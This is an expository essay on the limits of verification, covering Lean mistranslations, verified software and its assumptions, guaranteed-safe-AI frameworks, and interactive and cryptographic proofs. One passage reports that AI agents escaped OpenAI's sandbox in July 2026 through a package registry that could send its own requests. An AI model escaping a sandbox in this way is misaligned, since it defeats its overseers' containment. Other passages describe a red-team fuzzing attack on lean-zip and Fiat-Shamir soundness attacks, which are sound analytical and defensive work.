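The argument needs an undecidable question, and Alan Turing supplied one in 1936 when he proved that no program can always tell whether a given program halts. If such a program D existed, someone could write a program that runs D on its own source code, then loops forever if D predicts a halt and halts if D predicts a loop. D would be wrong about that program, so D can't exist. Whether a program is safe is also undecidable. If a program harmlessly simulates a Turing machine and then does damage once the simulation ends, it does damage exactly when the simulated machine halts. A procedure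 that could sort all safe programs from unsafe ones would therefore solve the halting problem. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that provability is undecidable too.

The five steps don't depend on how good the proposer is. It only has to be a program that always returns a candidate, so the result covers a model trained on every proof ever written as well as a program that tries all strings in order. Removing the budget doesn't help much. If the proposer eventually tries every candidate, the pair will find a witness whenever there is one, but it will run forever when there is none, and an observer can't tell whether a search that is still running will eventually succeed.

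A better proposer finds witnesses sooner. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, tested this on small logic programs with eight inputs and seven gates, each of which could be AND, OR or XOR. Each task was to choose gates that reproduce a given table of outputs. Trying the 2,187 possible programs blindly took 1,094 calls to the checker on average. A second method kept every counterexample the checker returned and skipped candidates that those examples ruled out. It averaged 10.42 calls, not counting the work of skipping candidates. Both methods solved all 2,187 tasks. When Lu allowed changes only to the four gates nearest the inputs, only 81 tasks had a solution, so no search method could solve more. Lu used no language model, and if a complete search of such a finite set finds no solution, none exists in that set. The experiment therefore separates the effect of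 faster search from the effect of allowing more programs.

Kang and Kim's theorem doesn't identify the problems on which the pair fails, and infinitely many wrong answers can still be a negligible share of all problems. So a mathematician with a few thousand conjectures to try can't use the theorem to predict how many the pair will miss. Kang and Kim acknowledge that their note rests on long-established results.

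Their all-or-nothing notion of assurance is more open to dispute. They call a statement assured only if someone has derived it in a consistent formal system chosen beforehand. By their own definition, passing a million tests gives no assurance about a program's next untested input. An engineer can reasonably object that enough randomly chosen tests do limit how often the program is likely to fail on similar inputs. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017) offers a graded alternative. It calls a hypothesis "verifiable in chance" if, for any chosen error bound, some method keeps the chance of wrongly accepting the hypothesis within that bound and, if the hypothesis is true, becomes ever more likely to accept it as data accumulate. The theorem about wrong "no" answers holds under either notion.

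Strong evidence should still be distinguished from proof. Blanchard and colleagues describe a six-state machine called Antihydra, whose chance of ever halting is about 5 in 10^224,394,395 on a probabilistic estimate, yet they count the question as open. Such estimates treat the machine's behaviour as if it were random, and a bad model can assign probability 1 to halting for a machine that provably never halts.

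### How one proof covers every case

Undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that is true of the program's state at the start and stays true after every step.

Take a program that counts the cars in a car park. The counter c starts at 0. When a car enters, the program adds 1. When the exit sensor fires, it subtracts 1, but only if c is above 0, in case the sensor fires by mistake. The claim is that c never goes negative, whatever happens and for however long. There are infinitely many possible sequences of entries and exits, so nobody can test them all. The invariant "c is a whole number and c ≥ 0" needs only three checks:

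- At the start, c = 0, so the invariant holds.
- Suppose it holds before some event. An entry raises c to c + 1, which is at least 1. An exit signal with c ≥ 1 lowers it to c − 1, which is at least 0. An exit signal with c = 0 changes nothing. In each case the invariant still holds afterwards.
- Whenever the invariant holds, c is not negative.

The invariant therefore holds after the first event because it held at the start, after the second because it held after the first, and so on. This is proof by induction. The middle check works for any value of c that satisfies the invariant, so it covers every sequence of events without tracing each one. The proof is about the program as written, so it applies to the deployed counter only if the counter matches that program.

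Invariants are often harder to find than this. Suppose the program counts shoes in pairs, adding 2 or subtracting 2, and before subtracting it checks only that c is not 0. The counter still never goes negative, but "c ≥ 0" no longer passes the middle check, because c = 1 satisfies it and 1 − 2 = −1. The counter never reaches 1, since it starts at 0 and changes by 2 each time, but the invariant has to rule that value out. "c is even and c ≥ 0" works, because if c is even, non-negative and not 0, it is at least 2, so subtracting 2 leaves it non-negative.

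Language models can help here because a wrong suggestion does no harm if a sound verifier checks it. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program in which a variable x must never end up equal to 700. The invariant x > 0 is true but does not rule out 700. Another true invariant, that x always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, does rule it out because 700 is a multiple of 7. The system uses a conventional program verifier to check whether the suggested invariant is true and whether the final claim follows from it. The verifier may return "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive", and the method requires only that the first two results be correct.

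GPT-5.2, the best of the nine models tested, gave 710 correct invariants on 866 programs. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, its suggestions let the verifier solve 21 programs that it could not solve alone. With a limit of 500 seconds, they added only one, so the model mostly saved time on this benchmark.

The Busy Beaver proof uses invariants on a much larger scale. Almost all of its automatic methods look for a set of configurations (a machine's state, head position and tape contents) that includes the starting configuration and that the machine can never leave or halt in. These methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs.

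Some true universal claims have no proof in a given theory. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 748-state machine that halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem ZF cannot prove that it does.

### What "no problem found" means

Suppose a judge reviews a proof and reports that step 7 divides by a number that could be zero. Anyone can check step 7. If the objection is right, the proof as written fails regardless of the judge's error rate, though the theorem may still be true. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) builds this kind of check into its definition of a critique, which consists of a claim and a witness that lets a verifier evaluate the claim. The witness might be a counterexample, a failing test, a contradiction within the answer, or a gap such as a major claim with no justification.

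*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests whether automated verifiers can name specific flaws in proofs. Expert referees have already found errors in the proofs, and a verifier gets credit for naming the same concrete fault, such as a missing condition or a cited result that doesn't exist. This is stricter than checking whether the verifier rejected the proof, since it could have rejected it for a bad reason. But GPT-5.5 decides whether two descriptions match, and it is instructed to treat the referees' list as complete. Calling the list complete is a universal claim, and a verifier that found a real error the referees had missed would get no credit for it.

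If the judge instead returns "no problem found", the reader has nothing to check except the proof itself. The verdict means that the judge searched for a flaw and did not find one, so its value depends on how likely the judge was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose that half of 100 proofs are flawed and the judge never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80% of the flawed proofs, it passes 60 proofs, of which 10 are flawed. If it catches only 20%, it passes 90, of which 40 are flawed. The reader sees the same verdict in both cases. Even a measured catch rate may not hold for a prover who has studied the judge.

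A proof checker also accepts a proof when it finds no error, but its acceptance is conclusive if the checker works, because it applies exact rules to each of the proof's finitely many steps. A judge can also go through an ordinary written proof line by line, but it has no exact rule for whether an English sentence follows from the ones before it.

*Theoria* (2026) describes a verifier that records the state of an argument after each step and checks that every change is permitted. It cannot detect a mistake that leaves every recorded change permitted. For example, if the prover misreads "at most" as "at least" in the original problem, every later step can be valid, and the verifier may accept a correct solution to the wrong problem. *Theoria* includes a separate check of the starting point against the problem's wording, but a subtle misreading can get past this check, as can happen when someone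 translates a problem into Lean.

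## Whether the proved statement is the one that was meant

The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so if the problem was mistranslated, it can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A person or a model has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim, and how well they can do that depends on what the claim is about. Mathematicians usually have agreed definitions to compare with. Software engineers have them for only some parts of a program, such as a file format, and there is no agreed formal definition for a claim like "this assistant is harmless".

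### How a translation goes wrong

Here is Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, with one slip:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h1 : 2 < n) (h2 : n % 2 = 2) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q := by
  exfalso; omega
```

The condition `h2` should require n to be even, meaning that dividing n by 2 leaves remainder 0, but the author typed 2 instead of 0. No number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 2, so the theorem covers no numbers. Logicians call a statement vacuous when it is true only because nothing meets its conditions. The last line derives a contradiction from `h2`, and Lean accepts the proof.

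A translation can also be too weak. Suppose the author gets the remainder right but writes "p is prime or q is prime" where the conjecture has "and". Then n = 2 + (n − 2) works for every even n, since 2 is prime. One can detect a vacuous statement by looking for a number that meets its conditions. In the first version, 4 should meet them but doesn't. This test misses the error in the weak version because 4 does meet its conditions, so somebody has to read the statement and notice the "or".

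Library conventions cause subtler errors in the formal statement. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translator who forgets these conventions may state something quite different from the textbook. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, told The Indian Express that a Lean proof is by no means the final word on whether a result means what it should. One of her reasons was that people can prove "junk" theorems in Lean, of which 1/0 = 0 is the usual example.

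Translations that are too weak do more damage than translations that are too strong. A statement that is too strong is often false, so the search for a proof fails and someone rechecks the translation. A statement that is too weak is easy to prove, so the error is easier to miss. Suppose a system translates 100 open conjectures, 90 of them faithfully and 10 in a form that is far too weak. Its prover proves all 10 weak statements but only 5 of the faithful ones, since those are real open problems. Lean correctly accepts all 15 proofs, but 10 of them do not prove the intended conjecture.

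A judge can then compare each formal statement with the English. If it rejects eight of the ten weak statements and passes all the faithful ones, seven proofs remain, of which five prove the original English conjecture. A better kernel can't improve that rate, because the remaining errors come from the translator and the judge.

Measurements on real problems also show a large loss at this step. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems stated in both English and Lean. The best published accuracy was 97% for translating problems into Lean and 69% for proving the Lean versions. If the two kinds of error were independent, a system that started from the English text should have solved about 67% of the problems, but the best such system solved about 36%. Much of the shortfall came from the benchmark itself, where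 the English and Lean versions disagreed on more than half of the problems. On a corrected version, the best result was 70%.

One remedy is to give the comparison to a person. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, describe a procedure with four stages:

1. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof in English and another criticises it, until the critic accepts or the rounds run out.
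2. The prover translates the accepted proof into Lean.
3. A human confirms that the premises and the conclusion of the Lean version match the English ones.
4. Lean checks everything in between.

They show that if a proof gets through all four stages, the Lean version is a valid proof of the intended theorem, provided neither Lean nor the human has made a mistake. The English proof may still be wrong. They also worry that people trust anything labelled "formally certified", so a mistranslated premise would be extremely hard to catch later.

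The human stage has been slow. Le Duc and Liberti report that their procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and almost a third of 66 open conjectures, but they warn readers at the start of their paper not to take any of the proofs as correct until the checking is finished.

A well-organised release can reduce how much a person has to check. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, it listed the twelve main formal statements with their files and axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader can then compare twelve statements instead of working through 249 pages. The file containing the list gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun. Until peer review begins, a reader who relies on the translation into formal statements is trusting a model's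 judgement of that translation.

### The right theorem with a different proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid into a singularity, where the equations break down, in finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that the problem has several versions. Most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean a version with no outside force, which this proof does not address, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. Someone who reads only that Navier–Stokes "has been solved" may therefore believe more than the theorem states, even though Lean has checked the proof.

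The announcement came with a paper in English and a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they do not contain the same argument. They show how this can happen with a small example, the true claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. That factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the successful check was not evidence for the original argument.

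The Navier–Stokes mismatches are in the supporting results. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution, given bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. Both proofs add up contributions from infinitely many frequencies, and the Lean proof uses the extra derivative to make those contributions shrink faster. The paper and the Lean version also prove different bounds on the pressure, using different methods, and neither bound clearly implies the other.

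None of this suggests that the theorem is false, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The gap matters to people who want to use the paper, because a mathematician who borrows the four-derivative lemma for another problem is relying on a result that the Lean code has not confirmed.

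Bastounis and colleagues trace such gaps to how developers define success. The model revises its Lean code until the code proves the given theorem, and no step compares the code's reasoning with that of the original written proof. If the written proof contains an error that cannot be repaired, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't help, because someone must still check the translation and compare the two arguments.

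Language models can still help compare the paper with the code. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes. Anyone can check a reported mismatch by opening the paper and the code at the places named, though the researchers found this slow and delicate. A report of no further mismatches would be much weaker evidence that the rest of the code is faithful to the paper.

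They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical English is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with program safety, this limit applies only to methods that must work in every case. A mathematician can still work out what a particular lemma means.

### OpenAI's catalogue

The manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 came from an evaluation in which an internal model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. After the three withdrawals, 719 manuscripts remained in the catalogue. OpenAI's repository lists the main results of 300 of them, about 42%, as formalised in Lean. The other 419 have only an argument in English.

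OpenAI is cautious about that larger group. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company warned some unformalised results could contain issues. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the company describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

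The three withdrawals came from one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had taken from it. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, correcting statements as well as repairing proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that an error had spread. He told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

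The main doubt about the 300 formalised results is Buzzard's first question, whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. When Kang and Kim looked at the catalogue on 9 October, its list of formalisations gave the review status as "unchecked". One entry states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is short and uses a function that Mathlib already defines, so an expert could review it quickly. A result that depends on fifty new definitions would take far longer to review.

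Experts are also scarce. Buzzard went through thirty manuscripts in his own area of number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification.

### What verified software takes for granted

A proof that a program meets its specification depends on assumptions about everything the program runs on. The best-known programs with such proofs are the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, both from the 2000s.

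Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that about 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel always behave as an abstract specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the compiler from these assumptions on some processors by extending the proof to the compiled program. The specification describes what the kernel does but not how long each operation takes, so the kernel can satisfy it even if one program can infer another's secrets from small delays.

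The C compiler CompCert comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested it and other C compilers with Csmith, which generates random programs to expose wrong results. They found many bugs in the ordinary compilers. In CompCert they found none in the verified optimisation stages, but several in parts that the proof did not cover. For example, the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside one kind of instruction, so the compiler could emit an instruction that doesn't exist. The proof was valid, but it relied on a description that didn't fully match the real processor.

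A recent case shows both a missing specification and a faulty assumption. Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, built a library called lean-zip for compressing files. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) puts the work at about two months, from February to April 2026, and some 660 sessions with Claude Code. The main theorem says that for any data under one gibibyte, at any compression level,

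decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This covers every possible input of that size. But the equation alone would also hold for a compressor that left the data unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same. It also doesn't cover files that lean-zip didn't create, which are the kind an attacker would send.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes setting a Claude agent to attack the library over a weekend in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, so that evidence of verification wouldn't lead the agent to stop early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on many altered inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code nearly 106 million times.

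They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is an impressive result for a compression library. They did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives had no theorems at all. It reads the size of the compressed data from the file's header and asks for that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A ZIP file of 156 bytes that claims to hold several exabytes makes the program crash.
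- Lean's runtime reserves 24 bytes more than the amount a program requests. If the request is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wraps around and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program then writes whatever it reads into that tiny space and overruns it.

The runtime bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so it could affect any Lean program that reads files this way. Neither bug contradicts the theorem. Whether the article's title is fair depends on what one calls "the program". As with con-leche, the proof covers only source code. A user also depends on the runtime, the archive reader and the operating system, and loses data if any of them fails.

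Users therefore benefit from knowing which parts of the running system the proofs cover. The same programmer compares lean-zip with CompCert because in both cases only the unverified parts failed. This is good evidence for formal verification, and also a reason to read the list of assumptions before trusting a label such as "verified".

### Tests as partial specifications

Most software has no formal specification, so developers use tests instead. A test specifies the correct behaviour for only one or a few inputs, so even a suite of tests leaves most cases unspecified. Suppose the tests for a sorting function check only that the output is in order. A function that always returns the empty list passes, because an empty list is in order. The tests also need to check that the output contains the same items as the input.

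Tests can also be too strict. If a task asks for a clear error message but the test requires one exact wording, the test will reject correct programs that word the message differently. In proof-system terms, the sorting tests are unsound and the error-message test is incomplete.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks drawn from real projects. It uses tests to decide whether a model's change to the code solves a reported problem, but many of those tests reject correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests with this flaw. That is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole benchmark even if every unaudited task is sound. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the unaudited tasks, because one would expect broken tests to be more common among tasks that models often fail.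 OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

The word "Verified" in the name referred to an earlier round of screening in which people had approved these tests. A program rarely makes mistakes in running tests, but its verdict on a model's code is only as good as the tests. If a model fails a tenth of the tasks, the score does not show how many of the failed answers were correct.

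### Specifying safety in the physical and social world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to the effects that AI systems have on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is not possible, the guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm.

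In an invented example, an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and the specification requires the water to stay below 40 metres. According to the world model, rain and rivers raise the level by at most half a metre an hour, and open gates lower it by 0.8 metres an hour. The controller has the gates open within an hour after the water reaches 39 metres. In that hour the level rises to at most 39.5 metres, and then it falls, because water leaves faster than it arrives. This proves that the water stays below 40 metres under every pattern of rain that the world model allows.

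A storm that raises the water by 1.5 metres an hour would take it to 40.5 metres before the gates opened. The proof would still be valid, but the world model would be wrong. Or the water behind the dam might stay below 40 metres while the released water floods a village downstream, a harm the specification doesn't cover.

The agents' escape from OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 involved a faulty model of the sandbox, according to Kang and Kim. OpenAI had tested the sandbox assuming that the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, was a channel for fetching software. The deployed registry could also be made to send requests of its own. They argue that a safety proof based on the tested model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped. Mathematics has no such gap between a model and a deployed system because its objects aren't deployed, whereas security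 proofs do have this gap and adversaries look for it.

Critics of the framework doubt that its methods can address the dangers people care about most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or human society accurate enough to support strong guarantees about either. A claim such as "this assistant is harmless" is even harder to guarantee, because whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. For example, knowing how much of a common painkiller damages the liver protects one reader and endangers another. The claim also depends on what counts as harm, and people disagree about that even when they know all the facts.

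Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues accept that writing the specification and the world model is hard, but they argue that a useful specification need not capture everything people value. It can cover one setting and rule out particular outcomes, and it can be stricter than necessary. The world model can include uncertainty, and AI systems can help write both the specification and the model, with people auditing the result. They also treat each component as a matter of degree, so a rough world model or a narrow specification can still be better than none.

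This answer works better for the dam than for the assistant. The dam's engineers can plan for twice the worst recorded storm and add a limit on the flow downstream, and opening the gates too early now and then does little harm. A specification that forbids the assistant to give instructions for making nerve agents could be worth having, but proving that the assistant meets it would support only a claim about nerve agents, which is much narrower than a claim of harmlessness. Even the narrower claim needs a formal test of which texts count as instructions.

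The obvious way to get such a test is to train a model to recognise dangerous text and use its score in the specification. A verifier could then prove that the assistant never produces an answer that scores above some threshold. That proof would only be about the scores, even if it were sound. To conclude that the answers are safe, one would still have to know how often the scoring model is wrong, and whether it is wrong about the kind of answers the assistant gives.

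## How randomised and cryptographic proofs bound the chance of error

A proof checker goes through every step of a proof, which can take a great deal of time and memory. A verifier that makes random checks can do far less work, but it has a small chance of accepting a false claim. Mathematicians can bound that chance for every prover, however skilled, as long as the prover cannot predict the random choices.

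### Checking a matrix product with coin flips

A matrix is a table of numbers. Suppose a prover supplies three matrices A, B and C, each with n rows and n columns, and claims that C is the product AB. Recomputing the product by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker check in the 1970s:

1. Flip a fair coin for each column to get a list r of n zeros and ones.
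2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br), which equals (AB)r.
3. Multiply C by r, and accept if the two answers agree.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² multiplications, so the whole check takes about 3n². For n = 10,000, that is 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover instead submits a C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). If the coins give r = (1, 1), then A(Br) is (41, 93) but Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects. If they give r = (1, 0), then A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and the verifier misses the error. The verifier catches the error for two of the four possible lists.

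The verifier misses a wrong C with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is d times the j-th coin, plus a sum that depends only on the other coins. Whatever the other coins show, the two possible results of the j-th coin give values that differ by d, so at most one of those values is zero. Entry i is therefore zero with probability at most 1/2, and the verifier misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. The bound holds however the prover chose the matrices.

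If each round uses new, independent random choices, the probability that all 40 rounds miss an error is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. For n = 10,000, the 40 rounds take about an eightieth of the work of recomputing the product. A correct C passes every round, so a single failure proves that C is wrong.

Checking random entries of C would work much less well, because if one entry in 100 million is wrong, a spot check almost always misses it. Freivalds' check combines all the entries before comparing, so it is as likely to detect one wrong entry as a thousand.

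The guarantee fails if the prover knows the coins in advance. If the verifier always uses r = (1, 1), the prover can submit a C whose second row is (44, 49). Both entries are wrong, but they still add up to 93, so repeating the check 40 times with the same r would not catch the error. Asking a judge the same question 40 times may not help much either, since its answers may all share one mistake.

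The verifier can also replace the coins with random numbers from a larger range. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo the prime 1009, so numbers wrap round to 0 on reaching 1009, as hours do on a clock. If the verifier fills r with random numbers from 0 to 1008, at most one value in each position can hide an error, so each round misses an error with probability at most 1/1009. Four rounds then do about as well as 40 rounds with coins. But the check now compares only remainders, so an entry that is off by exactly 1009 will pass, and designers of larger systems have to guard against this.

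### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages. The verifier must work quickly and can make random choices, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. The exchange must be complete and sound, as defined earlier. Freivalds' check is a very short interactive proof in which the prover only sends C. Goldreich (2008) explains in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that, unlike traditional proofs, such systems carry a probability of error, but it has an explicit bound that repetition reduces.

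Longer exchanges can check much larger computations. Many use the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. It checks the sum of a formula over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. For example, g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3, again modulo 1009, takes the values 3, 3, 4 and 6. The sum is 16, but a cheating prover claims 17.

1. The prover must send a formula for the sum over y, with x left open. The correct one is 4x + 6, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 16. To match the claim of 17, the prover sends 5x + 6 instead.
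2. The verifier picks x at random, say 10. The prover's formula gives 56, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 56. The true sum is 46.
3. The prover must send a formula in y. The correct one is 20y + 13, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 46, so the prover sends 30y + 13.
4. The verifier picks y at random, say 7. The prover's formula gives 223. The verifier works out g(10, 7) = 153 and rejects.

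A prover who starts with a false claim has to send a false formula, since the correct one would fail the addition check. In this example the formulas are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. The false formula therefore agrees with the correct one for at most one of the 1009 values the verifier might pick. If the verifier picks that value, the prover's claim becomes true and the prover can answer honestly from then on. The chance of this happening in either of the two rounds is at most 2/1009.

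In general, the chance of error is at most nd/|F|, where n is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable, and |F| is how many numbers the verifier can choose from. With 30 variables, the prover has to process a sum of more than a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 short rounds and one evaluation of g at the end.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended this to whole computations in the GKR protocol. They write a computation as a circuit made of layers of additions and multiplications. A claim about the output is a sum over values in the layer below, so sumcheck reduces it to a claim about a random combination of those values. Repeating this layer by layer leaves a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) gives an error bound proportional to D log S/|F|, where D is the number of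 layers and S is the size of the circuit. The bound holds even if a cheating prover has unlimited computing power. It grows only with the logarithm of S, so making each layer a million times wider hardly weakens it.

### Proofs and arguments

Cryptographers reserve the word "proof" for a system that is sound against every prover, and call a system an "argument" if it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Convincing arguments for false claims may exist, but finding one would take more computation than anyone can carry out.

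Practical systems usually settle for arguments because they need commitments. A language model has billions of weights, the numbers learned in training, and reading them all would be impractical for a verifier. The prover instead commits to the weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them, and later reveals only the parts the verifier asks for.

A common way to commit to a model's weights is a Merkle tree. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. The prover hashes each weight, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This last hash, the root, is the commitment. To reveal one weight out of a billion, the prover sends it with about 30 neighbouring hashes, and the verifier recomputes the root from them.

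The prover can cheat by finding two pieces of data with the same hash, committing to one and later revealing the other. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than 256-bit strings. For a good hash function, the best known general search takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, too many for any real computer. A prover with unlimited computing power could do it, so a system that relies on Merkle trees this way is an argument. In *Computationally Sound Proofs*, a study of short arguments, Silvio Micali names an earlier construction by Joe Kilian as the most relevant to his own.

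### Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash

An interactive protocol needs a verifier who is present to choose random challenges. It also convinces only that verifier, because anyone who reads the record later may suspect that the two sides agreed on the challenges beforehand. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover take each challenge from a hash of everything sent so far, so that anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the record. If the prover changes a message to suit a challenge, the challenge changes as well.

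However, a prover who generates the challenges by hashing can make attempts in private. If an attempt to cheat fails, the prover can alter a message slightly, get new challenges and try again. If the interactive protocol has an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ per attempt, cheating takes about a trillion attempts on average. A live verifier would notice the failures long before then, but nobody else sees those on the prover's own computers. A prover who computes Q hashes can raise the error from ε to about Qε, so designers start from a much smaller ε. With ε = 2⁻¹⁰³, even 2⁶⁰ hashes give a cheating prover only about a 2⁻⁴³ chance of success.

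That calculation treats the hash as a perfectly random function, an idealisation that cryptographers call the random-oracle model. A real hash function is a short public program that a prover can study. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that are secure in the idealised model but fail with any real hash function, though these were artificial protocols designed to fail.

In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the same failure can occur in arguments based on the GKR protocol, which are used in practice. For any hash function a designer picks, they construct a circuit, tailored to that function, for which the argument accepts a false claim. The interactive GKR protocol remains sound, and the failure comes from replacing the verifier's random coins with hash outputs.

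The risk from this attack depends on who chooses the circuit. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the affected situations "still highly contrived", but thinks the result rules out any general proof that the method is secure. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the equations to be proved. A cheating prover who writes the program can prepare a passing record before the equations are fixed. To repair this, Fenzi derives the first challenge from the generated equations instead of the program. Fenzi proves that this change makes the system as sound as the same protocol for equations that no program generated.

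Careful work on GKR now treats the protocol with truly random challenges separately from the version that takes its challenges from a hash. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) has a machine-checked core proof, but all its probability bounds assume truly random challenges. It makes no security claim about the hash version, which is the one people run.

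### Proving that a model produced an answer

Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted language model cannot tell which model produced the reply. The provider may have used a cheaper model or cut the answer short. A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model, run on a particular input, produced a particular output.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that does this for models with about 30 billion parameters (weights). The verifier starts with a commitment to the weights, the prompt, the answer and a random number that the client chose. The argument then establishes that:

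- the weights match the commitment;
- the model, run on the prompt with those weights, produces exactly this answer;
- wherever the model picks its next word at random, the choice follows from a seed that depends on the client's number;
- the answer ends where the model's rules say it should.

Without the last condition, the beginning of a genuine answer would also pass, so the provider could truncate answers. The client's number stops the provider from trying many seeds and returning the answer it prefers, though it could still refuse requests until it gets a seed it likes.

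Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The result can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the program and with the batch of requests that the hardware handles together. A small difference can change one word and then every later word. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and rounds in a fixed way at every step.

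Sable works modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion, so a calculation can be correct modulo p but wrong in ordinary arithmetic. The whole-number version prevents this by including limits in each step that keep its numbers below p. In one test, Solberg forged a step by letting a number wrap round modulo p. The verifier rejected the forgery with the relevant limit in place and accepted it with the limit removed.

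A similar problem affects lookups, in which the prover shows that each value comes from a permitted table. The method counts how often each value occurs, modulo p. A forbidden value that occurs exactly p times has a count of 0, as if it had never occurred. A run of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) needs about 700 billion lookups, enough for a count to reach p. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of about a billion, each smaller than p.

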